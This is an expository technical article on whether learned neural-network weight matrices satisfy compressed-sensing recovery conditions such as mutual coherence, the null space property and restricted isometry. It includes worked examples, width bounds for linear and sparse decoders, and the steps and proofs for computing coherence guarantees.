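# Restricted isometry and mutual coherence in learned neural weight matrices

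## Sparse recovery, mutual coherence and restricted isometry

Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a long, sparse vector (one whose entries are mostly zero) from a small number of linear measurements. *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* (Kutyniok, 2012) dates the field to two 2006 papers, one by Donoho and one by Candès, Romberg and Tao. Compressed sensing has since cut the time of some MRI scans by a factor of six or more. Whether recovery works depends on the measurement matrix, and the two best-known tests of such a matrix are mutual coherence and the restricted isometry property. If the matrix passes either test, an efficient algorithm recovers the sparse vector exactly.

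These tests are relevant to neural networks because a network layer appears to represent many more features (properties of the input, such as whether a text is in French) than it has dimensions. The layer's activity then resembles compressed measurements of a long list of features, most of them absent, and the learned matrix serves as the measurement matrix.

### Why sparsity helps

The measurement is $h = Ax$, where $x$ is a vector of $N$ numbers, $A$ is a $d \times N$ matrix, and $h$ is a vector of $d$ numbers. The vector $h$ is the sum of the columns of $A$, each multiplied by the matching entry of $x$. When $N$ is greater than $d$, there are more unknowns than equations. If one $x$ fits $h$, infinitely many do, because adding any vector $v$ with $Av = 0$ leaves $h$ unchanged. These vectors $v$ make up the null space of $A$, and most of sparse recovery theory is about their structure.

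Sparsity is the extra information that can single out one solution. A vector is $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of its entries are nonzero, and its support is the set of positions of its nonzero entries. If we knew the support, we could discard the other columns and solve an ordinary least-squares problem, but the support is not known in advance.

Three unit vectors in the plane, 120° apart, show what sparsity can and can't do:

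$$a_1 = (1, 0), \quad a_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad a_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The three columns add up to zero, so the null space consists of the multiples of $(1,1,1)$. If $x = (3,0,0)$, then $h = (3,0)$, and the solutions are $(3+t,\, t,\, t)$. Only $t = 0$ leaves a single nonzero entry, so knowing that $x$ is 1-sparse is enough to recover it. If $x = (3,1,0)$, the solutions are $(3+t,\, 1+t,\, t)$, and three of them are 2-sparse, namely $(3,1,0)$, $(2,0,-1)$ and $(0,-2,-3)$. Knowing that $x$ is 2-sparse is therefore not enough to recover it.

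*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three vectors to represent red, green and blue. A dark red and a salmon pink map to the same point of the plane, but different mixtures of at most two colours never do, because the amount of a colour can't be negative. Requiring nonnegative entries would also pick out $(3,1,0)$ in the example above. The classical conditions allow entries of either sign, while many models of network features assume nonnegative entries, so a learned matrix can fail a classical condition and still be good enough for the features it carries.

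### Spark and the null space property

The spark of a matrix is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns. The vector $h$ determines every $k$-sparse $x$ if and only if the spark is greater than $2k$. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (Lu, 2026) gives the full proof. If two different $k$-sparse vectors produce the same $h$, their difference lies in the null space and has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, so some $2k$ or fewer columns are dependent. Conversely, if $2k$ columns are dependent, splitting the coefficients of the dependency into two groups of $k$ and flipping the signs in one group gives two $k$-sparse vectors with the same $h$. The three vectors in the plane have spark 3, so $h$ determines every $k$-sparse $x$ only for $k = 1$.

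A matrix of independent Gaussian entries has spark $d+1$, the largest possible value, with probability one. For $d = 768$, this guarantees uniqueness up to $k = 384$. However, spark doesn't distinguish columns that are nearly dependent from columns that are far from it, so a tiny error in $h$ may lead to a completely different $x$. Spark also doesn't provide a way to find $x$. Trying every support is infeasible, since there are roughly $10^{40}$ of them with 50,000 columns and $k = 10$.

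Two algorithms avoid the search. Basis pursuit picks the vector consistent with $h$ that has the smallest ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. Orthogonal matching pursuit is a greedy algorithm that picks one column at a time. At each step it adds the column with the largest absolute inner product with the residual, the part of $h$ not yet fitted, and then refits $h$ using all the chosen columns together. It stops when the residual is zero.

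Basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit both recover the vector in the 1-sparse example. For $x = (3,1,0)$, basis pursuit compares candidates whose absolute entries sum to 4, 3 and 5, and returns the one with the smallest sum, $(2,0,-1)$. This is the wrong vector, and nothing in the output indicates the error. Orthogonal matching pursuit correctly picks $a_1$ first, but the residual then has inner products of equal size with $a_2$ and $a_3$, so the second pick is arbitrary.

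For basis pursuit there is again an exact condition, the null space property of order $k$. For every nonzero $v$ in the null space and every set $S$ of $k$ positions,

$$\sum_{i \in S} |v_i| < \sum_{i \notin S} |v_i|.$$

The inequality comes from comparing a $k$-sparse $x$ with support $S$ to another solution $x + v$. Moving from $x$ to $x + v$ lowers the sum of absolute entries inside $S$ by at most the left-hand side, and raises the sum outside $S$, where $x$ was zero, by the whole right-hand side. If the right-hand side is always larger, every other solution has a larger total, so basis pursuit returns $x$. If the inequality fails for some $v$ and $S$, the part of $v$ inside $S$ is a $k$-sparse vector that basis pursuit can't be relied on to return, because the negative of the part outside $S$ gives the same $h$ with a sum no larger. The vector $(1,1,1)$ satisfies the inequality at order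 1, since $1 < 2$, but not at order 2.

"Exact" recovery here means recovery of every $k$-sparse vector. A matrix that fails the null space property may still allow recovery of most of them. In the plane example, basis pursuit recovers every 2-sparse vector whose nonzero entries have opposite signs but fails to recover any whose nonzero entries have the same sign, so the property fails at order 2 even though half the sign patterns are recovered.

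### Mutual coherence and restricted isometry

Spark and the null space property depend on every choice of $k$ or $2k$ columns. Mutual coherence, $\mu$, is a substitute that is easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine between two different columns. If the columns have unit length, $\mu$ is the largest absolute off-diagonal entry of the Gram matrix, the table of all inner products between columns. A smaller $\mu$ means the columns are closer to perpendicular, but the Welch bound gives a positive lower limit on $\mu$ whenever $N > d$. Both basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit recover every $k$-sparse vector if $k < \tfrac12(1 + 1/\mu)$. The plane example has $\mu = \tfrac12$, so this condition allows $k = 1$, which is the correct limit for that example.

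Coherence usually underestimates how well larger matrices recover sparse vectors, because its guarantee treats every pair of columns as if it were as correlated as the worst pair. One pair of near-duplicates among 50,000 columns pushes $\mu$ close to 1 and leaves no useful guarantee for the whole matrix, although sparse vectors that use neither column may still be recoverable.

Restricted isometry looks at groups of columns. The constant $\delta_k$ is the smallest $\delta$ such that

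$$(1-\delta)\,\|x\|^2 \le \|Ax\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\,\|x\|^2$$

for every $k$-sparse $x$, where $\|x\|$ is ordinary length. So any $k$ columns have to behave almost like perpendicular ones. The recovery theorems use $\delta_{2k}$, because the difference of two $k$-sparse vectors is $2k$-sparse: a small $\delta_{2k}$ means that distinct sparse vectors stay about as far apart after measurement as they were before. This gives something spark doesn't, namely stability. If $x$ has $k$ large entries and a tail of small ones, Kutyniok's version of the theorem bounds the error of basis pursuit by a constant times the sum of the tail's absolute entries, divided by $\sqrt{k}$. For neural networks that matters a good deal, since nobody expects an activation to be an exact sum of a few directions.

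For the three vectors in the plane that form the columns of $A$, $x = (1,1,0)$ has squared length 2 and $Ax$ has squared length 1, while $x = (1,-1,0)$ has squared length 2 and $Ax$ has squared length 3. $A$ therefore multiplies squared length by ½ in the first case and 1½ in the second, so $\delta_2 = \tfrac12$. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, prove that basis pursuit recovers every $k$-sparse vector when $\delta_{2k} < \tfrac13$, a condition this matrix fails at $k = 1$. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the sharp form of the theorem, which replaces ⅓ with $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$, and the matrix meets that condition. Basis pursuit does recover every 1-sparse vector here, because the ⅓ condition is sufficient but not necessary.

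A bad $\mu$ or $\delta$ also need not mean bad recovery because both can be affected by a change of coordinates that leaves the null space property intact. Multiplying $A$ on the left by any invertible matrix stretches and shears the space that $h$ lives in. This can change the lengths of the columns of $A$ and the cosines between them, but, as Lu points out, the null space stays the same, so the null space property holds or fails just as before. Part of a poor score may therefore come from a distortion that an analyst could undo before running basis pursuit.

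| Condition at sparsity $k$ | If it holds | If it fails | Computing it for a given matrix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spark above $2k$ | $h$ determines every $k$-sparse $x$ | Two $k$-sparse vectors share one $h$ | NP-hard |
| Null space property of order $k$ | Basis pursuit recovers every $k$-sparse $x$ | Basis pursuit is unreliable on some $k$-sparse $x$ | NP-hard |
| $k < \tfrac12(1 + 1/\mu)$ | Basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit recover every $k$-sparse $x$ | No conclusion | Easy |
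| $\delta_{2k}$ below a recovery threshold | Basis pursuit recovers every $k$-sparse $x$, stably | No conclusion | NP-hard |

No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in reasonable time. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*, proved the three hardness results in the last column.

### Why random matrices became the standard

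A whole field relies on restricted isometry even though it is hard to check. Researchers avoided having to check individual matrices by drawing the matrix at random and proving that nearly every draw has the property.

Fix one sparse vector $x$ and fill $A$ with independent Gaussian numbers, scaled so that $\|Ax\|^2$ equals $\|x\|^2$ on average. The squared length of $Ax$ is a sum of $d$ independent terms, and the probability that it strays far from its average falls exponentially in $d$. This has to hold for all supports together, and there are at most $(eN/k)^k$ of them, a number whose logarithm is $k \log(eN/k)$. (Within one support a finite grid of test vectors is enough.) Once $d$ exceeds a constant times that logarithm, the failure probabilities add up to almost nothing. Hence the rule that a random matrix meets restricted isometry, with high probability, when

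$$d \ge C\, k \log(N/k)$$

for some constant $C$. According to Kutyniok no matrix of any kind can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The width needed grows only logarithmically with the number of columns: for $N = 50{,}000$ and $k = 10$, $k\log(N/k)$ is about 85, before multiplying by $C$, which the theorem leaves unspecified.

Explicitly constructed matrices have much weaker proven guarantees than random ones. For nearly all of them, the proofs require $d$ to be at least of order $k^2$. Bandeira and colleagues know of only one unconditional construction that allows a smaller $d$, and the improvement is slight.

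Random matrices also allow sparse recovery in cases the worst-case theorems don't cover. Bandeira and colleagues ran basis pursuit on Gaussian matrices with 100 columns, varying the number of rows from 1 to 100 and the sparsity from 1 to the number of rows, with 50 random trials for each combination. Recovery went from almost certain failure to almost certain success across a narrow boundary. So a Gaussian matrix of the same shape is a natural baseline for any other matrix.

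The result for random matrices is only a benchmark, though. Bandeira and colleagues remark that in applications the physics of the scanner or radar usually dictates the matrix. Trained networks are a worse case, because the theorem covers only matrices drawn at random from certain distributions. A trained matrix isn't drawn from any of them, so having the right $d$, $N$ and $k$ doesn't guarantee that it satisfies restricted isometry.

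### Learned matrices as measuring matrices

In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it in small networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the network gave two of them perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, the error in reading one feature that other active features cause. With the three vectors above and $x = (3,1,0)$, the inner products of $h$ with the columns are 2.5, −0.5 and −2, so the second feature looks absent and the third, which really is absent, looks strongly negative. If features are rare, such interference is rare too,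 and a nonlinear step can filter out small errors. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which traces the idea back to earlier work on embeddings, describes superposition as "arguably just taking these ideas seriously", meaning compressed sensing and the related theory of frames. If a layer does work this way, $h$ is its activation, the columns of $A$ are the feature directions, and $x$ is the sparse vector of how strongly each feature is present.

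*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) states that the features are recoverable if they are sparse enough and "the projection satisfies certain conditions". Training does not guarantee the second requirement. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the usual loss has no term for $\mu$ or $\delta$. If the model should treat two tokens nearly the same way, nearly parallel columns may even give the best predictions.

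Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that training brings some toy networks close to an equiangular tight frame, the arrangement with the lowest possible coherence. But Elhage and colleagues also found that their networks often ignore some features to make the others easier to recover. An ignored feature has a column of length zero or near it, which puts $\delta_1$ at or near 1, so the matrix as it stands fails restricted isometry even without interference between features.

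An analyst can run basis pursuit on $h$ from outside the network, but the network's next layer has only a matrix and a simple nonlinearity with which to recover the features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in $k$ to read back every combination of active features, while sparse optimisation needs a width linear in $k$, up to a logarithmic factor. A matrix can therefore meet the conditions for basis pursuit and still carry features that the network itself can't read out cleanly.

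Someone with a particular matrix to judge meets the questions in roughly this order:

1. Which matrix is it, and does anyone actually know it? The embedding matrix, which gives each token its input vector, and the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into a score per token, are there in the weights. The feature directions in the middle of a network are not, as Levine stresses, and someone has to estimate them first.
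2. What is $x$? One needs the number of nonzero entries, whether they can be negative, and the procedure that is supposed to read them back.
3. How large is $\mu$, and what sparsity does it guarantee?
4. If that sparsity is too low to be useful, does some small group of columns show that restricted isometry fails? A single bad group is enough to refute it.
5. If no bad group turns up, can any computable certificate prove more than coherence does?
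6. Where proof runs out, how often does recovery succeed on sparse vectors drawn at random, and on the ones that the network really produces?

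## Choosing the matrix, the sparse code and the decoder to be judged

Each recovery theorem is about a matrix, a set of sparse vectors and a decoder, the procedure that estimates $x$ from $h$, so a claim about a network has to name all three. Shi and colleagues show how much the vectors and the decoder matter with a small example. Two features share a single dimension, with columns 1 and −1, so $h = x_1 - x_2$. The mutual coherence is 1, the worst possible value, and recovery fails even at $k = 1$, because $(1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$ give the same $h$. But if each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active independently with probability $p$, a decoder that takes the positive part of $h$ as the first feature and the positive part of $-h$ as the second is wrong only when both are active. For $p = 0.01$ it leaves about 1% of each feature's variance unexplained, while the best linear decoder leaves half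 unexplained for any $p$.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) defines a feature as being in linear superposition if some linear decoder can reconstruct it to within a set tolerance, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can.

### Which matrix

The embedding matrix is the easiest candidate to obtain. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) describes it as a map from one-hot vectors (a 1 at the token's position, zeros elsewhere) into the model's width, typically taking 30,000 to 130,000 tokens into 768 to 8,192 dimensions. A one-hot vector is 1-sparse and its coefficient is always 1, so a single token can be recovered without restricted isometry, as long as no other token has the same embedding.

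Sums of token vectors are a harder test, and they occur in attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. Each head outputs a weighted average over positions. In the first layer, this is a sum of transformed token vectors, with one sizeable term for each token the head attends to. The matrix to test is then the embedding multiplied by the head's weights, and its rank is much lower than the model's width (64 against 768 in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model). Low coherence in the embedding is therefore weak evidence that the tokens can be recovered from the head's output.

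The embedding is also the one place in a network where we have a sparse code without learning one, since every column is exactly one token. But this description is incomplete, because training moves the vectors into an arrangement that carries meaning. Guha finds clusters around variants such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats", and speculates that "cat" and "dog" each lean towards a shared "animal" direction and not directly towards each other. If so, each token's vector is a sparse sum of directions that aren't tokens. This doesn't fit the usual account of superposition, in which some component computes a feature and then writes it into a crowded space, because no computation comes before the embedding. An analyst could train one sparse autoencoder on the learned vectors and another on random vectors of the same shape, and compare the errors. A small error on the learned vectors alone would prove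 little, because there are only some tens of thousands of vectors to fit, and a large enough autoencoder could give each token its own direction.

The network uses the unembedding matrix for a linear read-out of its final vector $h$, not to build $h$. It takes the inner product of $h$ with each unembedding vector to get the scores. Treating the unembedding as $A$ therefore adds the hypothesis that $h$ is close to a sparse sum of the unembedding vectors of a few plausible next tokens, which the architecture doesn't enforce. Even without this hypothesis, if two unembedding vectors are nearly parallel, their tokens get nearly proportional scores in every context.

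With tied weights, one matrix serves as both embedding and unembedding, but it resembles an unembedding more closely. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) compared each token's ten nearest neighbours in OLMo-1B, an open language model with tied weights, and in a later untied version. The tied matrix shared 73% of its neighbours with the untied unembedding and 50% with the untied embedding. The corresponding figures were 71% and 37% for a pair of Qwen3 models, and only 41% and 37% for GPT-Neo and Pythia, though those two models differ in more than the tying. A coherence figure from a tied matrix is therefore best compared with figures for unembeddings.

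For features in the middle of a network, the equation $h = Ax$ is itself a hypothesis. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) checked it on images in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They added a vision model's activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, and the sum came close to the activation for a picture of both. This supports the idea that activations add, but it doesn't identify the columns of $A$, so they estimate those by sparse coding. With no true features to compare against, they judge the estimate by how interpretable it is to people.

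Guha uses the embedding as a stand-in because, he argues, embeddings, unembeddings and features all share one space, though he calls the step from embeddings to features a hypothesis. If activations are sparse sums over tokens and features together, the full matrix contains the embedding's columns, so its mutual coherence is at least as high as the embedding's. High coherence in the embedding therefore implies high coherence in the full matrix, but low coherence in the embedding doesn't imply the same for the full matrix, because the feature columns haven't been checked.

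Researchers usually estimate the feature matrix with the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, using its decoder columns as $A$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating this dictionary as the unique set of features, because without further assumptions no reconstruction objective can separate two features that always occur together. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that many learned features merely reconstruct single tokens. The most common tokens each have their own feature and rarer tokens of similar meaning share features, so such a dictionary is partly a compressed copy of the vocabulary. Of the features examined, 76% responded to at least one individual token.

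*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested autoencoders on data where the true code is known. Once $d$ passed the compressed sensing threshold, sparse decoding run separately on each sample recovered the code almost perfectly. Autoencoders scored between 0.2 and 0.5 on the same measure, where 1 is perfect, whatever $d$ was. The paper attributes part of this gap to the fixed encoder, and in a separate comparison it finds that the learned dictionary is the bottleneck. So $\mu$ or $\delta$ computed from an autoencoder's dictionary describes an estimate of the true dictionary, and can be too high or too low. Splitting one feature into several near-copies raises coherence, while merging two overlapping features can lower it.

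### Which decoder

A linear read-out computes $\hat x_i = \langle b_i, h\rangle$ for a read-out direction $b_i$ and classifies feature $i$ as active if the result exceeds a threshold. For a common threshold to exist, the largest $\hat x_i$ among absent features must be below the smallest among active ones (Vompa, 2026, *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*).

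The direction $b_i$ may be the column $a_i$, but it doesn't have to be, and this weakens the link between coherence and linear read-out. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) constructs columns that are far from perpendicular but can still be read out accurately. Take nearly perpendicular unit vectors $c_1, \dots, c_N$ and two more, $a^*$ and $b^*$, nearly perpendicular to all of them and to each other. Let the columns be $a_i = c_i + 3a^*$ and the read-out directions $b_i = c_i + 3b^*$. Any two columns have a cosine of about 0.9, but $\langle b_i, a_j\rangle$ is about 1 when $i = j$ and about 0 otherwise, because $b_i$ is nearly perpendicular to the shared part $3a^*$. A linear read-out depends on the inner products between read-out directions and columns. This construction needs long vectors. The paper proves that if columns and read-out directions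 all have length close to 1, different columns must be nearly perpendicular when the read-out error is small. It also explains that an autoencoder's encoder and decoder directions differ because a feature has one direction that writes it and another that reads it.

Orthogonal matching pursuit starts with the same inner products as the linear read-out, then repeatedly picks an entry and refits. How much these extra steps help depends on the sizes of the active entries. Vompa reports that greedy subtraction has an advantage on language model activations, whose coefficients fall off steeply, and a smaller one in vision models, where the coefficients are flatter. For noisy $h$, the common variant of basis pursuit is the LASSO, which trades reconstruction error against the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries.

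A basis pursuit guarantee shows that the information is present in $h$, but not that the next layer can extract it. A neuron there computes one weighted sum of $h$, adds a bias and applies a nonlinearity. If the weighted sum is higher on some input without the feature than on some input with it, no choice of bias and increasing nonlinearity can reverse that order. Garg and colleagues use this argument to show that adding a bias and a ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) doesn't reduce the width required when the read-out must work on every $k$-sparse input. The two-feature example at the start of this section avoids this limit only because it allows errors on the rare inputs with both features active.

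Several layers together can decode more than one layer can. Vompa cites a proof by Liu and colleagues that transformers can implement iterative sparse decoding, and infers that a language model could hold features more densely than a standard autoencoder can read with its single-step encoder. Trained models may not do this. The next layer also doesn't have to read out every feature, so failing a bound that covers all $N$ of them doesn't prove that the network can't read the features it uses.

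### How much width each decoder needs

Garg and colleagues call recovery with a linear decoder "linear compressed sensing". They ask how large $d$ must be for some $A$ and some fixed set of read-out directions to recover, to within $\varepsilon$, every entry of every $k$-sparse $x$ with entries between −1 and 1.

The sufficient width follows from coherence. If $b_i = a_i$ and the columns have unit length, each other active feature adds an error of at most $\mu$. The total error is then below $k\mu$, so $\mu = \varepsilon/k$ is small enough. A random matrix reaches coherence $\mu$ when $d$ is of order $\log N/\mu^2$, so a width of order $k^2 \log N$ is sufficient for fixed $\varepsilon$.

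The lower bound on width is harder to prove, because it must hold for every choice of $A$ and of the read-out directions. The table of inner products between the two has rank at most $d$. By a theorem of Alon, a low-rank table with ones on its diagonal must have a large off-diagonal entry. Applying this to groups of about $N/4k$ features shows that if $d$ is too small, every such group contains a pair with interference above $\varepsilon/k$. Turán's theorem gives the minimum number of edges in a graph where every large group of points contains an edge. It implies here that some feature's read-out receives that much interference from at least $2k$ others. At least $k$ of those contributions share a sign, so activating those $k$ features produces an error above $\varepsilon$. The resulting lower bound on $d$ is of order $(k^2/\log k)\log(N/k)$, so the quadratic dependence on $k$ is almost unavoidable.

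Vompa's analysis requires less because it fixes one support and draws the columns at random. A $d$ of order $k \log N$ then suffices with high probability. In the worst case, $k$ errors of the same sign add up, whereas errors of random sign largely cancel, so their sum grows only like $\sqrt{k}$.

The table uses $k = 20$ and $N = 50{,}000$ with natural logarithms. The values omit all constants, so only comparisons between rows are meaningful.

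| Guarantee | Order of width | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear read-out of every $k$-sparse vector: sufficient | $k^2\log N$ | 4,300 |
| Linear read-out of every $k$-sparse vector: necessary | $(k^2/\log k)\log(N/k)$ | 1,000 |
| Linear read-out for one fixed support, random columns: sufficient | $k\log N$ | 220 |
| Basis pursuit for every $k$-sparse vector: sufficient | $k\log(N/k)$ | 160 |

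Where the constants are available, they widen the gap. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a 1% chance of failure, the proof by Garg and colleagues requires about 84,000 dimensions, more than there are features, so it guarantees nothing useful at this size. Vompa's formula requires about 2,600 if there is no noise. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* found that sparse decoding began to succeed at roughly $2k\ln(N/k)$ dimensions, which would be about 310 here. At this size, the lower bound for real-valued features applies only when $\varepsilon$ is above 0.89, which is hardly recovery at all, but the version for binary features requires only that $k$ be below $\sqrt{N}$, about 224.

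Vompa's fixed-support result is closer to what a network faces, since most combinations of 20 features never occur. Vompa also checked it by simulation, running 40,000 trials per setting with up to 24 active features, 4,096 columns and 512 dimensions. A Gaussian estimate of the failure rate closely matched the measured rate where failures were rare. But those trials used random columns and supports. In a trained model, features that occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", may have similar directions, and their interference then adds up. Vompa notes that this helps with familiar combinations but could hurt with unusual ones, such as "Christmas in July". A learned matrix therefore needs its own test, on both realistic and random supports.

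### The comparison in *Toy Models of Superposition*

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues compared their small networks with compressed sensing and explained how the two differ. Their decoder is one linear map followed by a ReLU, which is much weaker than solving an optimisation problem. They measure sparsity by the probability that an entry is zero, whereas the compressed sensing theorems count nonzero entries. Their features differ in importance, which is why the networks ignore some of them. Their networks learn the matrix, whereas compressed sensing requires one with restricted isometry or the null space property.

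"Toy Models of Superposition" says in a footnote that it expects the learned matrix to be "almost orthonormal" in the sense of Candès and Tao, which means restricted isometry. This is offered as an intuition and not tested. A theorem in the appendix assumes the property. It shows that if the network recovers every sparse vector with a small error and its first matrix has restricted isometry, then $d$ is at least of order $k\log(N/k)$. The proof turns the network into a sparse recovery algorithm by keeping its $k$ largest outputs and refitting on that support, then applies the known lower bound for such algorithms. The theorem limits how much superposition is possible, but it isn't evidence that a trained matrix has restricted isometry, because it assumes this.

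If each feature is active with a fixed probability $p$, then $k$ is about $pN$ and grows with the number of features, so $d$ must be at least of order $N p\log(1/p)$. For $p = 0.001$, that allows about 145 features per dimension, ignoring constants. The number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to the width, not exponentially. The exponential counts that people quote for superposition assume that $k$ stays fixed as $N$ grows.

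### Preparing the matrix

An analyst who has chosen a matrix still has to decide how to scale it, whether to centre it and which columns to keep.

Mutual coherence does not depend on the lengths of the columns, but $\delta$ does. Rescaling a column to unit length multiplies the matching entry of $x$ by the column's original length. The support and the spark stay the same, but basis pursuit can give a different answer because longer columns need smaller coefficients. For example, suppose we take the three vectors in the plane from the previous section and shrink $a_1$ to a third of its length. Then $x = (1, 0, 0)$ and $x = (0, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac13)$ both give $h = (\tfrac13, 0)$, but the absolute entries of the second add up to only ⅔. Basis pursuit returns the second vector, although it recovered every 1-sparse vector before. Unlike left multiplication, rescaling columns changes the null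 space. Autoencoder decoder columns often have unit length already. For an unembedding, the raw lengths affect the model's predictions, since a token's score depends on the length of its vector as well as on its angle to $h$, so results for unit-length columns may not hold for the matrix the model uses.

Subtracting the mean vector $m$ from every column removes a direction that all columns share. Such a direction raises $\delta_k$ as well as the cosines, and in some of Guha's models it is large: the average cosine between tokens lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and nearly all of these models have tied weights. Whether the subtraction is legitimate depends on the code, because

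$$\sum_i x_i (a_i - m) = h - \Big(\sum_i x_i\Big) m.$$

If the entries of $x$ have a known sum, the analyst can correct $h$ for the centring without losing information. The sum is known for a single token and for an attention head's weights, which add up to 1. Feature activations have no fixed sum, so the centred matrix no longer describes the measurements that the network makes. Centring an unembedding shifts all the scores by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities do not change. Centring changes the vectors' lengths, so it has to come before scaling to unit length.

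Vocabularies also contain tokens that training hardly ever used, and some matrices have padding rows that belong to no token. *LLaCO* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, left out near-zero rows and the mask token before ranking the remaining 130,068 token directions against one another. In the raw matrix, a column close to zero pushes $\delta_1$ to nearly 1 or higher, as an ignored feature does. After scaling to unit length, its direction depends on whatever small values training left, and two such columns can be nearly parallel and set $\mu$ for the whole matrix. Dropping these columns barely changes the width that the theorems require, but it can change $\mu$ completely. Any guarantee then covers only sums that avoid the dropped tokens. This doesn't matter for padding rows, but if an analyst drops rare words that do appear in text, the matrix looks better because the guarantee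 covers fewer sums.

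## Computing mutual coherence and the sparsity it guarantees

Once an analyst has chosen, centred and trimmed the columns, mutual coherence takes four steps to compute.

1. Divide each column by its length. Do this and everything after it in 32-bit arithmetic, even if the model stores its weights in 16 bits, because a 16-bit sum of thousands of terms can lose too much precision.
2. Split the columns into blocks of a few thousand and multiply each block by every other block and by itself. Each product is one tile of the Gram matrix.
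3. Ignore the diagonal of the full matrix and find the largest absolute entry in each tile. The largest over all tiles is $\mu$. Record which two columns produced it.
4. Before discarding a tile, add its entries, with their signs, to a histogram, and update a list of each column's largest absolute cosine and the column it occurs with.

For $N = 32{,}000$ and $d = 4{,}096$, the shape of the embedding matrix of Meta's Llama 2 7B, computing the full Gram matrix takes $32{,}000^2 \times 4{,}096 \approx 4 \times 10^{12}$ multiply-adds, or half that using symmetry. A graphics processor that sustains $10^{13}$ multiply-adds a second finishes in under half a second. Memory is the tighter limit, because the full matrix takes 4 GB here and 68 GB for a vocabulary of 130,000, which is the reason to compute it in blocks.

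The histogram takes almost no extra computation and is worth keeping because $\mu$ comes from one pair out of 512 million. $\mu$ alone can't distinguish a matrix with one bad pair from a matrix with a million of them.

### The guarantee and its proof

Suppose that

$$k < \tfrac12\left(1 + \tfrac1\mu\right), \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad (2k-1)\,\mu < 1.$$

Then every $k$-sparse $x$ is the unique sparsest solution of $Ax = h$, and both basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit find it. Tropp (2004) proved this for the two algorithms together in *Greed is Good*. The proofs below treat each claim separately and assume unit columns.

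**Uniqueness.** Take any $p$ columns and let $G$ be their Gram matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and entries of size at most $\mu$ elsewhere. Let $v$ be an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, and let $v_i$ be its largest entry in absolute value. Row $i$ of the equation $Gv = \lambda v$ is

$$(\lambda - 1)\,v_i = \sum_{j \ne i} G_{ij} v_j .$$

Since $|v_j| \le |v_i|$ for every $j$, dividing by $|v_i|$ gives $|\lambda - 1| \le \sum_{j\neq i} |G_{ij}| \le (p-1)\mu$. This is Gershgorin's theorem applied to a matrix with ones on its diagonal. If $(p-1)\mu < 1$, no eigenvalue is zero, so the $p$ columns are linearly independent. With $p = 2k$, the condition $(2k-1)\mu < 1$ makes any $2k$ columns independent. The spark is then greater than $2k$, so $h$ determines every $k$-sparse $x$.

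The same inequality also bounds the restricted isometry constant. The eigenvalues for $k$ columns limit how much $A$ can stretch or shrink a vector supported on those columns, so $\delta_k \le (k-1)\mu$, as Lu notes. For $k = 2$ this is an equality. When only $\mu$ is known, the coherence theorem gives a stronger recovery guarantee than this bound. The theorem requires only $(2k-1)\mu < 1$, while combining the bound with the sharp threshold that Levine gives for $\delta_{2k}$ requires $(2k-1)\mu < 0.71$.

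**Basis pursuit.** Here it is enough to prove the null space property. If $Av = 0$, then $v_i a_i = -\sum_{j \ne i} v_j a_j$. Taking the inner product of both sides with $a_i$ gives $|v_i| \le \mu \sum_{j\ne i}|v_j|$, and adding $\mu|v_i|$ to both sides turns this into

$$|v_i| \le \frac{\mu}{1+\mu}\,\sum_j |v_j| .$$

So no entry of a null vector can hold more than a fraction $\mu/(1+\mu)$ of the total. Any $k$ entries together hold at most $k\mu/(1+\mu)$ of it, which is less than half exactly when $k < \tfrac12(1+1/\mu)$. Less than half inside every set of $k$ positions is the null space property of order $k$. (Readers may also meet the condition $\mu < 1/(3k)$, which Lu derives by a looser argument. It certifies about a third fewer active entries.)

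**Orthogonal matching pursuit.** Let $c$ be the largest absolute coefficient in $x$. The column with this coefficient has an absolute inner product with $h$ of at least $c - (k-1)\mu c$, since each of the other $k-1$ active columns can cancel at most $\mu c$. A column outside the support has an absolute inner product of at most $k\mu c$. The first pick is therefore correct if $1 - (k-1)\mu > k\mu$, which is again $(2k-1)\mu < 1$. After the refit, the residual is still a combination of the same $k$ columns, so the same comparison applies to the next pick. The residual is also perpendicular to the columns already picked, so the algorithm never picks one twice and finds the whole support in at most $k$ steps.

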